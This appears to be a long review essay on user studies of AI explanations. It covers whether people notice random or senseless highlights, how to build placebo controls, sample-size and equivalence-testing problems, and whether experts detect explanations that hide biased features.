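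The pension participants who received placebic explanations rated them only slightly less helpful than the other group rated the real ones, even though they had just taken a test. A test might help people notice an empty explanation if they judge explanations partly by how well they then perform. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which people overrated their understanding of a system after reading explanations of individual outputs, then lowered their ratings after taking a test.

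## Do users notice when highlighted words or image regions are random or senseless?

A highlight always marks something, so it can't be empty in the way that "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated" is empty. But it can be unfaithful, marking something that had no part in the output, or senseless, marking something that no sensible person would use. A highlight can have either fault without the other.

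Most experimenters have used random highlights, which tend to have both faults, so when trust falls it is hard to tell which one people responded to.

### Random words beside good and bad programs

In 2019, Papenmeier and colleagues varied the quality of both the program and its highlights. Of the 327 online participants, 286 finished the survey and passed an attention check. They imagined running the social media pages of a company with teenage and young adult customers, and had to find the offensive tweets. The second round repeated the 15 tweets from the first and added the program's verdicts. The researchers introduced these tweets as "very similar" to the first set, although they were identical.

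The researchers tested three programs. The best was a neural network that classified about 97% of test tweets correctly. The middle one was a simpler model that adds up a weight for each word. The researchers reduced its accuracy to 76% by setting every positive weight to 1 and every negative weight to −1. The worst was the same kind of network as the best, but trained on reversed labels, so it was right only 3% of the time. Each program came with properly selected highlights, random highlights or none, which made nine groups of about 32 people.

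An algorithm called L2X selected the four most decisive words for the two networks. For the middling program, the researchers could read the decisive words from its weights. When they reran each program on the coloured words alone, it gave the same label as before for 97% to 100% of tweets with selected words and 72% to 77% with random ones. When they kept only one word, the label stayed the same for at least 97% of tweets with the best-ranked word and 58% to 64% with a random one.

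Random words did better than the 50% expected from guessing because some of them were the right words. Tweets in the study had 14 or 15 words on average, so four random picks would include the most important word about 28% of the time. Someone in a random group would typically see that word coloured in about four of 15 tweets. The quality of the random highlights also varied between the study's ten sets of tweets. In one set, they reproduced the best program's label 93% of the time, nearly as often as the selected highlights did, so some people in the "random" groups saw little that was visibly wrong.

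Average reported trust was as follows:

| Program's accuracy | Selected words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **97%** | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| **76%** | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| **3%** | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than highlights did. People trusted every version of a more accurate program at least as much as any version of a less accurate one. Highlights of either kind slightly lowered trust in the best program, perhaps because even the selected words reflected statistical patterns that looked odd to people. Highlights made no difference to trust in the worst program, which contradicted people's judgement on almost every tweet.

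Random highlights did worse than selected ones only with the middling program. The gap was about 0.8 standard deviations and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who saw random words also felt they understood the program less (2.9 versus 3.8 out of 5).

The random words were drawn the same way for every program, so the highlights themselves can't explain why people objected to them with one program and not another. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people became more attentive because the middling program made three or four mistakes in 15 tweets. People had little reason to study the best program's highlights. This is plausible, but there is only moderate evidence of a real difference between the two programs. The gap between random and selected words was 0.4 points larger for the middling program, with a standard error of about 0.17 if the groups were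 of equal size.

People's behaviour with the middling program was more revealing than their behaviour with the best one, because it gave them more chances to disagree. The percentages below are shares of the occasions on which someone could have made each change:

| Change of label, 76% program | Selected words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| From wrong to the program's right answer | 27% | 19% | 33% |
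| From right to the program's wrong answer | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| Gave up a wrong answer that the program shared | 9% | 19% | 5% |
| Gave up a right answer that the program shared | 1% | 5% | 1% |

With random highlights, people accepted fewer of the program's corrections and more often abandoned an answer that the program agreed with. This sometimes helped them, because some of those answers were wrong, but they also abandoned more right answers. The last two rows give a rough hit rate and false-alarm rate for spotting the program's mistakes. By that calculation, people were more willing to disagree with the program when it showed random highlights (the criterion fell from about 2.0 with no highlights to 1.3), but they were hardly better at telling when it was wrong (d′ was about 0.8, compared with 0.7 with no highlights). These figures rest on few occasions per person.

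For the middling program, people's questionnaire answers matched their behaviour fairly well, as random highlights lowered their trust and made them follow the program less. For the best program, people reported equal trust with random and selected words, but were more easily misled when they saw the selected words. Even then, random highlights didn't make people more careful than having no highlights did.

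People's answers to another question suggest that their ratings partly reflected their general impression of the program. They rated the worst program as much less predictable than the best one (about 2 versus 3). Yet the worst program almost always gave the opposite label to the best one, so anyone who noticed this could have predicted it just as well.

### Senseless highlights that could be faithful

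In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested whether highlights made sense to people. They could not test faithfulness because there was no real classifier. Sixty students looked at 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label from an imaginary program. The labels were right for 95% of the photographs in some groups and 70% in others. Some students saw only the labels, while others also saw transparent red boxes that the researchers had drawn by hand. Sensible boxes covered eyes, ears, snouts and paws, and senseless ones covered the background or an indistinct patch of fur.

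The researchers first showed the boxes to 14 other people and asked how well each box picked out what distinguished the animal. They redrew or dropped a box unless at least 80% of the ratings matched what they had intended. These raters separated sensible boxes from senseless ones with a d′ of at least 1.7. Because the researchers chose the boxes for being obvious, this figure can't be used to predict how well people would judge a real program's output.

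After the 40 photographs, the students saw 50 new ones without labels or boxes and predicted whether the program would get each one right. They then estimated the program's accuracy as a percentage.

Students who had seen senseless boxes expected more mistakes from the program than did students who had seen sensible boxes or none, although it had been equally accurate for all three groups. The kind of explanation accounted for about 29% of the variation in how far their predictions missed the program's true accuracy. For the single percentage estimate, it accounted for 13%, and senseless boxes differed reliably only from no boxes. Students who saw sensible boxes did not expect the program to do better than those who saw none did, so there was no sign that students gave the program undeserved credit because its boxes looked sensible.

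This is a clear effect for a study with only about 20 people for each kind of explanation. However, after each of the 40 photographs, the students had to rate how well the boxes explained the label, so they looked at the boxes far more closely than most users would. The experiment shows how people respond to senseless highlights once they have examined them, but not how often they would examine the highlights unprompted.

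The students may also not have made a mistake. Nourani and colleagues say the students underestimated the program, because it had been right more often than they predicted. But the researchers also point out that senseless boxes can be faithful, since a program may rely on a patch of grass. If so, a program that got 38 out of 40 photographs right might easily fail on the next 50. The students in the 2016 husky experiment were right to reason this way when they saw that a classifier had used the snow. The cat and dog students could not have known that the researchers had invented the boxes. The effect was larger for predictions about new photographs than for the overall estimate, which fits this reading, although the difference could also be because the overall estimate was a single percentage, a cruder measure.

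### When people don't know which words should matter

Few people know what gives away a fake hotel review, though most know that a swear word matters in an offensive tweet and that a cat can be recognised by its face. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half from TripAdvisor and half invented by paid writers. People who judged the reviews without help were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. A simple program that gives each word a weight was right 87% of the time.

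Each experimental group had 80 online workers. Every worker judged whether 20 reviews were genuine or fake and earned a bonus for each correct answer. One group saw the program's verdict with the ten most heavily weighted words shaded in blue, the most important ones darkest. Another saw the verdict with ten random words shaded. The shading did not show whether a word pointed towards a genuine review or a fake one, so workers could not check the shading against the verdict.

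People gave the same answer as the program for 78.7% of reviews with the real highlights and 73.4% with the random ones. Random highlights also produced significantly more agreement than a verdict with no highlights. The other results allow a rough estimate of that increase. People who saw only the verdict got 61.9% of the reviews right, and they followed the program at least as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Because the program was 87% accurate, they agreed with it on at most about 66% of reviews. Random highlights therefore added at least 7 percentage points of agreement, and replacing them with real ones added another 5.

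More than half of the highlights' effect therefore came from having any highlights at all. Random highlights had the opposite effect with the middling tweet program, where they made people less inclined to follow it. Random highlights most likely worked in the hotel reviews because they don't look wrong to someone who doesn't know which words should be highlighted.

Highlights may also have worked partly by making the program seem more capable, regardless of which words were highlighted. In a related test, Lai and Tan told people that the program was about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing between two answers. People still agreed with the program more than when they were given no accuracy figure. The increase disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times".

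The 5-point gap between real and random highlights needs a different explanation. Lai and Tan take it as a sign that people can get some useful information from the program's weights. One participant, who saw highlights without verdicts, described looking for reviews full of "My's" and "I's" because a fake review in the practice round had many of them highlighted. Real highlights, unlike random ones, mark the same kinds of word from one review to the next. People could have found the real ones more convincing because of that consistency, without being able to tell whether the program used those words.

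People who saw real highlights agreed with the program more often, but they were no better at judging when to agree. The reported accuracy and agreement rates imply that they followed it on about 79% of the reviews it got right and 74% of those it got wrong, a difference that was not statistically reliable. People who saw random highlights did follow right verdicts reliably more often than wrong ones (p = 0.015). The experiment did not compare those two differences directly, so it does not show that random highlights are safer. But real highlights clearly made people more confident in the program even when it was wrong.

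### Noticing without following the program less

People who can see that a highlight is wrong may still do nothing about it. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most saw a program's guess first, and some of these also saw a saliency map, which colours each part of a photograph by how much it supposedly influenced the program.

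There were three kinds of map:

- **Faithful maps** came from the program that made the guesses. They mostly coloured the areas around the eyes, lines on the face, and the mouth and nose.
- **Maps from the wrong program** came from a second program. The researchers had trained it on photographs whose backgrounds they had made lighter or darker according to the person's age. These maps often coloured both the face and the background.
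- **Random maps** had blotches of colour around the edge of the photograph, chosen without reference to what was in it.

The program and its guesses were the same in every case, so only the maps could cause a difference between the groups. The workers also received a short guide to reading the maps and were told to take them into account.

The researchers measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the program's. Trust did not differ significantly between any of the maps, or between any map and the program's guess alone. This held even for photographs on which the program was badly wrong. The average error in people's guesses was 8.0 years with faithful maps, 8.5 with maps from the wrong program and 8.7 with random maps. It was 8.4 years with the program's guess but no map, and 10.0 with no help.

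These results don't show that people ignored the maps. The errors fall in the order one would expect if bad maps did some harm, though the differences may be due to chance. The data are also consistent with random maps moving people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the program's, about 40% of the usual distance. But the experiment does rule out a large loss of trust among people who saw blotches of colour on a wall.

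Afterwards, the workers used a single item to rate how easy the maps were to understand and how reasonable they seemed. The averages were 5.37 out of 7 for faithful maps, 5.05 for maps from the wrong program and 4.71 for random maps. Chu and colleagues were surprised that the random maps scored so well. Combining the two qualities in one item may partly explain this, since a map can be easy to understand without being reasonable.

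The written comments show that some people did notice. One described the maps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another wrote that the program had done badly at recognising faces, "but the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". That was reasonable, because the worker could see the face and check the program's guess against their own rough idea of the age, so the map had little to add. Even the faithful maps did not significantly improve people's guesses, so people had no strong reason to behave differently when the maps were bad.

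The researchers expected bad maps to matter more if people didn't know how accurate the program was, so they withheld that information from two further groups. Withholding it made no significant difference. Other workers were shown the program as a cartoon robot called "Pat", a teammate who wasn't perfect. They also had an average error of 8.0 years, so the cartoon had about as much effect as the faithful maps.

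People thus rated the maps a little differently but made much the same guesses, the reverse of the pattern for the best tweet program. Papenmeier and three colleagues returned to highlighted words in a larger study, *It's Complicated* (2022). Visser and colleagues list it among several studies in which reported trust and behaviour diverged, and cite it for the point that some people find it hard to reflect on their own attitude to a system. If so, a random highlight could influence people or put them off, and they could sincerely report neither effect.

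### Taking a senseless highlight at face value

The results make most sense if people judge a highlight by whether it falls on something they think should matter. That would explain why random words put people off in tweets but encouraged them in hotel reviews. People also seem more likely to notice senseless highlights when they have a reason to look, such as the middling tweet program's mistakes or a question about every box, and when they care what the highlight implies. They may not care if they can check the answer for themselves, as with the ages.

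Another possible explanation is that the studies measured different things. Senseless highlights most clearly lowered people's opinions of a program, reducing trust in the middling tweet program and the expected accuracy of the animal classifier. When researchers measured agreement with the program on the case at hand, senseless highlights increased it for hotel reviews and had no reliable effect for ages. People may think less of a program in general because of a senseless highlight but still accept its next answer. Separating the two explanations would require taking both measurements in tasks where people know what should matter and in tasks where they don't.

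Lower trust after a random highlight is weak evidence that a user has detected an unfaithful explanation, because believing the highlight can also lower trust. Suppose that a program works well but its highlights are random. A user who detected this would conclude that the highlights don't show how the program works, and would keep judging it by its results. A user who believed the highlights could conclude that the program must be poor because it bases its decisions on words like "the".

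The comments on the age maps suggest that people commonly believe the program used the highlighted parts. One worker who saw random maps gave the program's guesses little weight because it seemed that "the model was picking inaccurate locations". The locations were random, but the worker thought they showed where the program had looked. The worker who complained that the program was bad at recognising faces made the same mistake. None of these experimenters asked people directly whether they thought the program had really used the highlighted parts, though this would have been a simple way to tell the two reactions apart.

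A user can sensibly distrust a program without believing its highlights, because a developer who ships a broken explanation feature may have been careless elsewhere too. However, the researchers presented the highlights and the program as parts of one system, so the participants had little reason to think the two might be separate.

These experiments largely leave out the most important case, a highlight that looks right but is unfaithful. Researchers could easily produce one for tweets by colouring the rudest words, whichever words the program had used. Papenmeier and colleagues suggested that later research test whether people would accept highlights that look meaningful but don't match the program. If people judge highlights by their own sense of what matters, they should accept these readily.

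The age maps from the wrong program come closest to a test, because they partly coloured the face. They scored only 0.32 points below the faithful maps. One worker who saw them explained that a map affected the guesses if it was near "an area that might actually matter", such as the neck or the edges of the mouth. Otherwise, the worker dismissed it. All these maps were unfaithful to the program making the guesses, but by this rule the worker would accept any that happened to fall on the mouth. The worker would also dismiss a faithful map showing that a program relied on the wallpaper.

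## What does a placebo control show, and how should one be built?

If people do better or report more trust when they see an AI system's explanations, the content of the explanations may be the cause, or any explanation might have had the same effect. Comparing them with people who see no explanations can't separate these possibilities.

Patients often feel better after taking a sugar pill that they believe is medicine, so medical researchers count a new drug as effective only if it does better than a sham treatment. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, found a similar effect with software. They told some people that an AI was adjusting word puzzles to suit them, although no AI was involved. In experiments with 369 and 100 people, those who were told this expected to do better, and in the smaller experiment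 they also rated their own performance higher afterwards. They did not make reliably fewer errors.

Adding a group that gets placebic or random explanations splits the overall effect in two:

real − none = (placebo − none) + (real − placebo)

Subtracting the result with no explanation from the placebo result gives the effect of getting any explanation, and subtracting the placebo result from the result with real explanations gives the effect of their content. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, for example, having any highlights mattered more than which words they marked.

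An experiment needs both a placebic group and a group with no explanation, although Shymanski and colleagues propose replacing the second with the first. In their own chess study, real explanations reliably beat placebic ones but not the absence of an explanation. Unlike a sugar pill, a bad explanation can do harm by misleading or annoying people, and a real explanation will then look good by comparison even if it is no better than none.

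In medicine, a sugar pill also looks just like the drug, whereas people can read a placebo explanation and may notice that it is empty. If they do, the (real − placebo) term includes their reaction to the bad explanation as well as the value of the good one. Beating a placebo doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a convincing fabrication could beat it too.

### A placebo in a test of rental prices

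*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports an experiment with 796 online workers. Each worker saw ten Airbnb listings, with two models' predictions of the nightly price and the error in each prediction. A bar chart for each model ranked the features that supposedly mattered most to it, such as the number of bedrooms. The workers chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings.

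The researchers trained one model on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, then tested both on New York listings. The New York model was more accurate there, so it was the right answer. Some workers saw charts of the weights in a ridge or lasso regression, two simple kinds of model. Others saw attributions from SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the input features. The placebo group saw bars of random length. For each type of explanation, some workers saw "dense" data with 19 numerical features and the rest saw "sparse" data with eight more features, such as the type of room, which made eight groups of about 100 people.

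| Correct choices | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| **Ridge** | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| **Lasso** | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| **SHAP** | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With the sparse data, people who saw SHAP explanations scored 69.5%, 19.5 points above the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw random bars scored 60.2%, so about half of SHAP's apparent gain (10.2 points) did not depend on the content of the explanation.

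Dinu and colleagues suggest that people without useful information picked the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned against this. That rule gives the right answer for 5 of the 10 dense examples and 6 of the 10 sparse ones, very close to the placebo groups' scores. The researchers call this speculation and say it needs its own experiment. If they are right, the random bars had no effect, and people would also have scored about 60% with no chart. The experiment had no group without a chart to confirm this. The placebo still showed that 50% was the wrong baseline.

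Some of SHAP's remaining 9.3-point lead may also come from differences between the underlying models rather than from the chart's content. On the sparse data, the two SHAP models scored 0.65 and 0.29 for accuracy, while the two ridge models scored 0.61 and 0.46. The wider gap may have made the better SHAP model easier to pick, whatever the chart showed. On the dense data, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so neither was much better than the other. A cleaner test would keep the models and predictions the same and change only the chart. It would also use more than ten listings, because people's success depended more on the listing than on almost anything else the researchers measured.

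### Choosing the placebo

Researchers have built placebos in several ways, and each keeps different things constant:

| Placebo | Example | What stays the same | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Empty wording** | "This move is the most advantageous." | An explanation appears, in ordinary sentences | Length and detail |
| **Irrelevant reason** | "Alice should attend the first meeting because it is spring." | Length, and the mention of a specific fact | The reason looks absurd |
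| **Random content** | Bars of random length | Format and amount of detail | Plausibility, and consistency between cases |
| **Borrowed explanation** | An explanation of another week's forecast | Style, vocabulary and typical content | The text may contradict the case on screen |
| **Scrambled model** | A map of the important parts of a photograph, made from a network with random weights | The photograph and the method that draws the map | Sometimes almost nothing |

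Real explanations tend to be longer and more detailed than empty ones. If people prefer the real ones, the reason may be their length, which by itself raised ratings in the experiments on neuroscience explanations.

The irrelevant reason about spring comes from *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (2021), a study of software that advises people which meeting to attend. The researchers wanted to ask everyone how satisfying the explanation was. That question would have made no sense to a group without an explanation, but a placebo group can answer it. But an absurd reason may put people off, making the real explanations look better than they are.

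Lukassen and colleagues made placebo explanations for their electricity forecasts by shuffling the real ones between weeks. A borrowed explanation reads exactly like a real one, but it also contains some real information. If the previous week's consumption matters most in nearly every forecast, an explanation from the wrong week still conveys that. This placebo therefore tests whether it matters that an explanation fits the case, and may understate the value of the content as a whole.

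A placebo made by running the same explanation method on a scrambled model can fail, although it seems ideal because it removes only what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) show how in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. They also trained copies on shuffled labels, so that the copies could only memorise the answers. A saliency map that depends on what the classifier learned should change in both tests.

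Maps from two common methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, did change, but maps from guided backpropagation barely changed even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values soon lost all resemblance to the original, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a real one.

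Researchers using this placebo should therefore compare the two sets of maps before showing them to anyone. If the maps look the same, the experiment can't test people's judgement, because there is no difference to notice. The "real" maps are then hardly faithful either, since they don't depend on what the classifier learned.

The comparison should use the experiment's own images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of these tests depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

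The best placebo depends on the question. Empty wording is enough to test whether content matters. Researchers testing whether people can detect an unfaithful explanation need a placebo that looks as sensible as a real one. Borrowed explanations and scrambled models come closer to this than random or irrelevant content.

### Placebos for fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) studied three professionals who check an online retailer's payments for fraud. They judged 200 transactions from the payment details alone, then 200 with a program's risk score as well, then 300 with each of three kinds of feature attribution added. Their accuracy was 62% with the details alone, 51% with the score, and 57% to 60% with the score and an explanation. The explanations may have undone some of the harm from the score, although none of the three kinds differed significantly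 from the score alone. The experiment didn't include random or irrelevant explanations for comparison, so it couldn't show whether any benefit came from the content of the real ones.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran a new version of the earlier study with the same three analysts and added both kinds of placebo. The random explanations listed features picked by chance, and the irrelevant ones listed details that could not matter, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp. The researchers also used 500 transactions per condition and kept fraud at its actual rate of 15%, whereas half the transactions in the earlier study were fraudulent. They mainly measured the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through the analysts' mistakes.

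| Information shown | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Details only** | 9.5% | 79 | 49% |
| **Details and score** | 8.9% | 51 | 49% |
| **With real explanations (three kinds)** | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 | 38–41% |
| **With random explanations** | 9.0% | 56 | 39% |
| **With irrelevant explanations** | 9.7% | 62 | 30% |

The real explanations did not reliably improve decisions, and two of the three kinds made the analysts significantly slower than the score alone did.

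The analysts apparently noticed that the placebo explanations were poor. They were less confident in their decisions than with real explanations, and they rated the available information much lower than when they had only the details and the score, although they still had both. But they did not refer more cases to a senior colleague, which suggests that they did not become more cautious.

The analysts saw the placebos last and may have learned by then to ignore explanations, which could explain why the placebos changed their decisions so little. The order is less likely to explain the low ratings, since ratings otherwise rose as the experiment went on.

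Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the outcomes with placebos as similar to those with real explanations or the score alone. In the last column of the table, however, the analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 30% with irrelevant explanations. Each condition had only about 70 frauds, so the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, less than half of the 19-point gap. The gap may still be due to chance, because it is the largest of many possible comparisons, but the data do not show that irrelevant explanations are harmless. Three analysts are also too few to show how others would react, however many transactions they review.

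### What small samples miss

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. To compare the averages of two groups on those terms, they need roughly

people per group = 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. Very small groups need slightly more than this.

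| People per group | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 (nutrition app) | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 32 (tweets) | 0.7 |
| 63 (pensions) | 0.5 |
| 175 | 0.3 |

A difference of 1.3 standard deviations is huge, because it puts the average person in one group above about 90% of the other group. If the true difference is 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment with ten people per group has about a 10% chance of detecting it. If it does, the estimate will be about three times the true value or more, because a difference between groups of ten is significant only if it is at least about 0.94 standard deviations.

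Studies with a placebo control need large samples because they test for only part of the effect. Suppose that explanations raise trust by 0.6 standard deviations, and that half of that increase comes from getting any explanation, whatever it says. Detecting the whole effect takes about 44 people per group, but detecting the half that comes from content takes about 175, because halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

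*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, found that studies in which each person sees only one kind of explanation have about 350 participants on average. That is enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. Adding a third group for a placebo, without recruiting more people, raises the smallest detectable difference to nearly 0.4.

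Many researchers may not have done this calculation. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022, and 88% gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88% reported no power analysis.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "the same"

When a difference is not significant, the data are compatible with no difference but may also be compatible with a large one. Shymanski and colleagues predicted that satisfaction with placebic and real explanations would not differ significantly in the chess experiment. An experiment that is too small can confirm that prediction even if satisfaction does differ.

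An equivalence test assumes that there is a difference large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, and test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the researchers run one test in each direction, each with a 5% risk of error.

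Suppose people rate real explanations 0.1 points higher than placebic ones, and the equivalence margin is 0.3 points. If the standard error is 0.2, the interval runs from −0.23 to 0.43, and the experiment has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. If the standard error is 0.1, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.26, and the two kinds of explanation count as equivalent. With a margin of 0.5, they would have counted as equivalent in both cases, so researchers should fix the margin before they see the data. The pension experiment used a margin of 0.5 points and only narrowly met the test for equivalence.

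Showing equivalence also takes many people. With a margin of 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 190 people per group for 80% power, even if the true difference is zero.

Lukassen and colleagues used a related method to compare how accurately language models judged forecasts with and without explanations. To conclude that explanations had a negligible effect, they required a 95% probability that explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by between 0.84 and 1.20. In one comparison the probability was only 35%, so they could not draw that conclusion.

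They were less careful when they concluded that content played no part in the models' higher confidence. The difference between real and borrowed explanations was not significant (p = 0.12), but compared with no explanation, real explanations had an estimated effect of 1.10 (p = 0.002) and borrowed ones 0.68 (p = 0.051). Content could easily account for more than a third of the increase.

### How common placebo controls are

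*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that only 128 (0.7%) of 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability reported a study with human participants.

Studies that do test people usually compare explanations against a group that gets none. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) said most studies did this and mentioned placebic explanations as a proposed alternative. Ma's survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024, written in 2022) lists many studies that compare explanations with none but only a few that use random or uninformative ones. Rong and colleagues recommend always including a group without explanations, and adding random explanations when comparing different methods. They cite three studies that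 used random explanations.

Placebo controls are also rare in research on other kinds of software. Kosch and colleagues searched a major computer science library for publications that mentioned placebos and found 27 after excluding medical research and passing mentions. Only four compared a working system with a sham version.

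## Do experts see through explanations that hide what a model uses?

The fraud analysts gave poor ratings to explanations that listed irrelevant details. An explanation can also fail by leaving something out, and if every reason it lists looks sensible, even an expert has nothing odd to notice.

### A model for bail decisions

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this in 2019 with 47 law students. Sixteen said they knew the bail process in depth, and the rest said they had at least some familiarity with it. A US judge should release a defendant before trial only if the judge believes the defendant will not flee or commit another crime. The researchers had court records with 37 features for each defendant, and asked the students which ones a program should use and which it should ignore. Race and gender topped the list to ignore, while prior jail time and past failures to appear in court topped the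 list to use.

The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students most wanted. One of its rules labelled African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The model was itself a list of readable rules, so the researchers could check whether students would trust it once they knew how it worked. They also generated three summaries of the model, each a list of rules that agreed with it on at least 97% of test cases.

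Features such as neighbourhood can stand in for race, as in the earlier bail example, even when the match is imperfect. Suppose a model labels every black defendant risky and every white defendant safe, and that 490 of the 500 black defendants live in the north of the city and 490 of the 500 white defendants live in the south. The rule "defendants from the north are risky" then agrees with the model in 980 of 1,000 cases. The model's use of race rather than address shows only in the other 20 cases, which someone reading the rule doesn't see.

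In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the summaries, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's own rules** | 100% | 9.1% |
| **Summary with race, gender, jail and missed court dates** | 98.9% | 10% |
| **Summary with none of these four** | 97.3% | 70% |
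| **Summary with jail and missed court dates only** | 98.2% | 88% |

The last two summaries were misleading by Lakkaraju and Bastani's definition, because they led most students to trust a model that students rejected when they saw its rules. The researchers report a 9.8-fold rise in trust from the first row to the last. They do not give the group sizes, but the figures fit 1 student out of 11 and 8 out of 9. If so, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. The 9.8 figure is imprecise, though, because one more trusting student in the first group would have halved it. The difference between 70% and 88% is only one or two people, so it is weak evidence that mentioning the right features increases trust beyond the effect of leaving out the wrong ones.

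The students judged the reasons they were shown consistently. Nearly all of them rejected the model when the summary mentioned race and gender, even if it also mentioned jail and missed court dates, and their written comments mostly gave race and gender as the deciding point. Their legal knowledge therefore helped them tell acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones, but it didn't help them notice that a reason was missing, although the earlier survey had just asked them about these same features.

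The researchers had warned every student that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, which means that the model might not use the listed features at all. Most students who saw the last two summaries trusted the model anyway. Because everyone received the warning, the experiment can't show whether it reduced trust. The warning was also rather abstract, since it did not mention that other features could stand in for race.

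The six remaining students used an interactive tool that let them explore different summaries of the model and ask, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that experts can find an omission when they know what to ask about and have a way to ask.

### Telling people about the stand-in

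A clearer warning would identify both the stand-in feature and the feature it stands in for. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested such a warning on 350 non-expert online workers in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. The workers saw a program's predictions while judging whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The program predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. One version of the program used the applicant's gender. Another used the applicant's university and counted attendance at a women's college against the applicant.

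Some workers also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed. The charts were faithful, since they came directly from the program's weights. But with the university version, readers could see the bias only if they knew which colleges were for women.

Charts that listed gender helped people recognise that the program was unfair, but charts that listed the university did not. In both cases, people who saw charts accepted fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. Some seem to have adopted the program's bias against women's colleges. One worker wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

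After the workers had judged ten applicants, the researchers told everyone who had used the program that it was biased. They also told some of those with the university version which colleges were associated with women. The workers then judged ten more applicants. Learning about both the bias and the colleges made people more likely to call the program unfair, whether or not they had charts, but it made decisions fairer only among people with charts.

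People who had both charts and disclosure did not make reliably fairer decisions than people who had neither, so the disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm from the charts. The comparison between rounds is also imperfect, because nobody did the second round without some disclosure. Everyone had also answered a question about fairness between the rounds, which may by itself have changed their decisions.

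### An irrelevant signal that nobody mentioned

The law students knew that a model might use race, but people who test image classifiers often don't know what to look for. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise arthritis in knee X-rays from a tag that one hospital puts on its images, and the engineer who receives the finished classifier may never have thought about tags.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a spurious signal. The signal was a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, added to every training image of one class. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the signal to other images made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time.

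They then asked 200 people to assess classifiers of dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, so this was a sample of mixed expertise. The researchers warned one group about possible irrelevant signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one of these kinds of explanation, or none:

- **SmoothGrad** draws a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered, averaged over many slightly altered copies of the image.
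- **TCAV** scores how much an answer depends on a concept that the user has chosen to test, such as stripes.
- **Influence ranking** shows the training images that most affected the answer.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were as follows:

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
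|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SmoothGrad** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **TCAV** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Influence ranking** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **None** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

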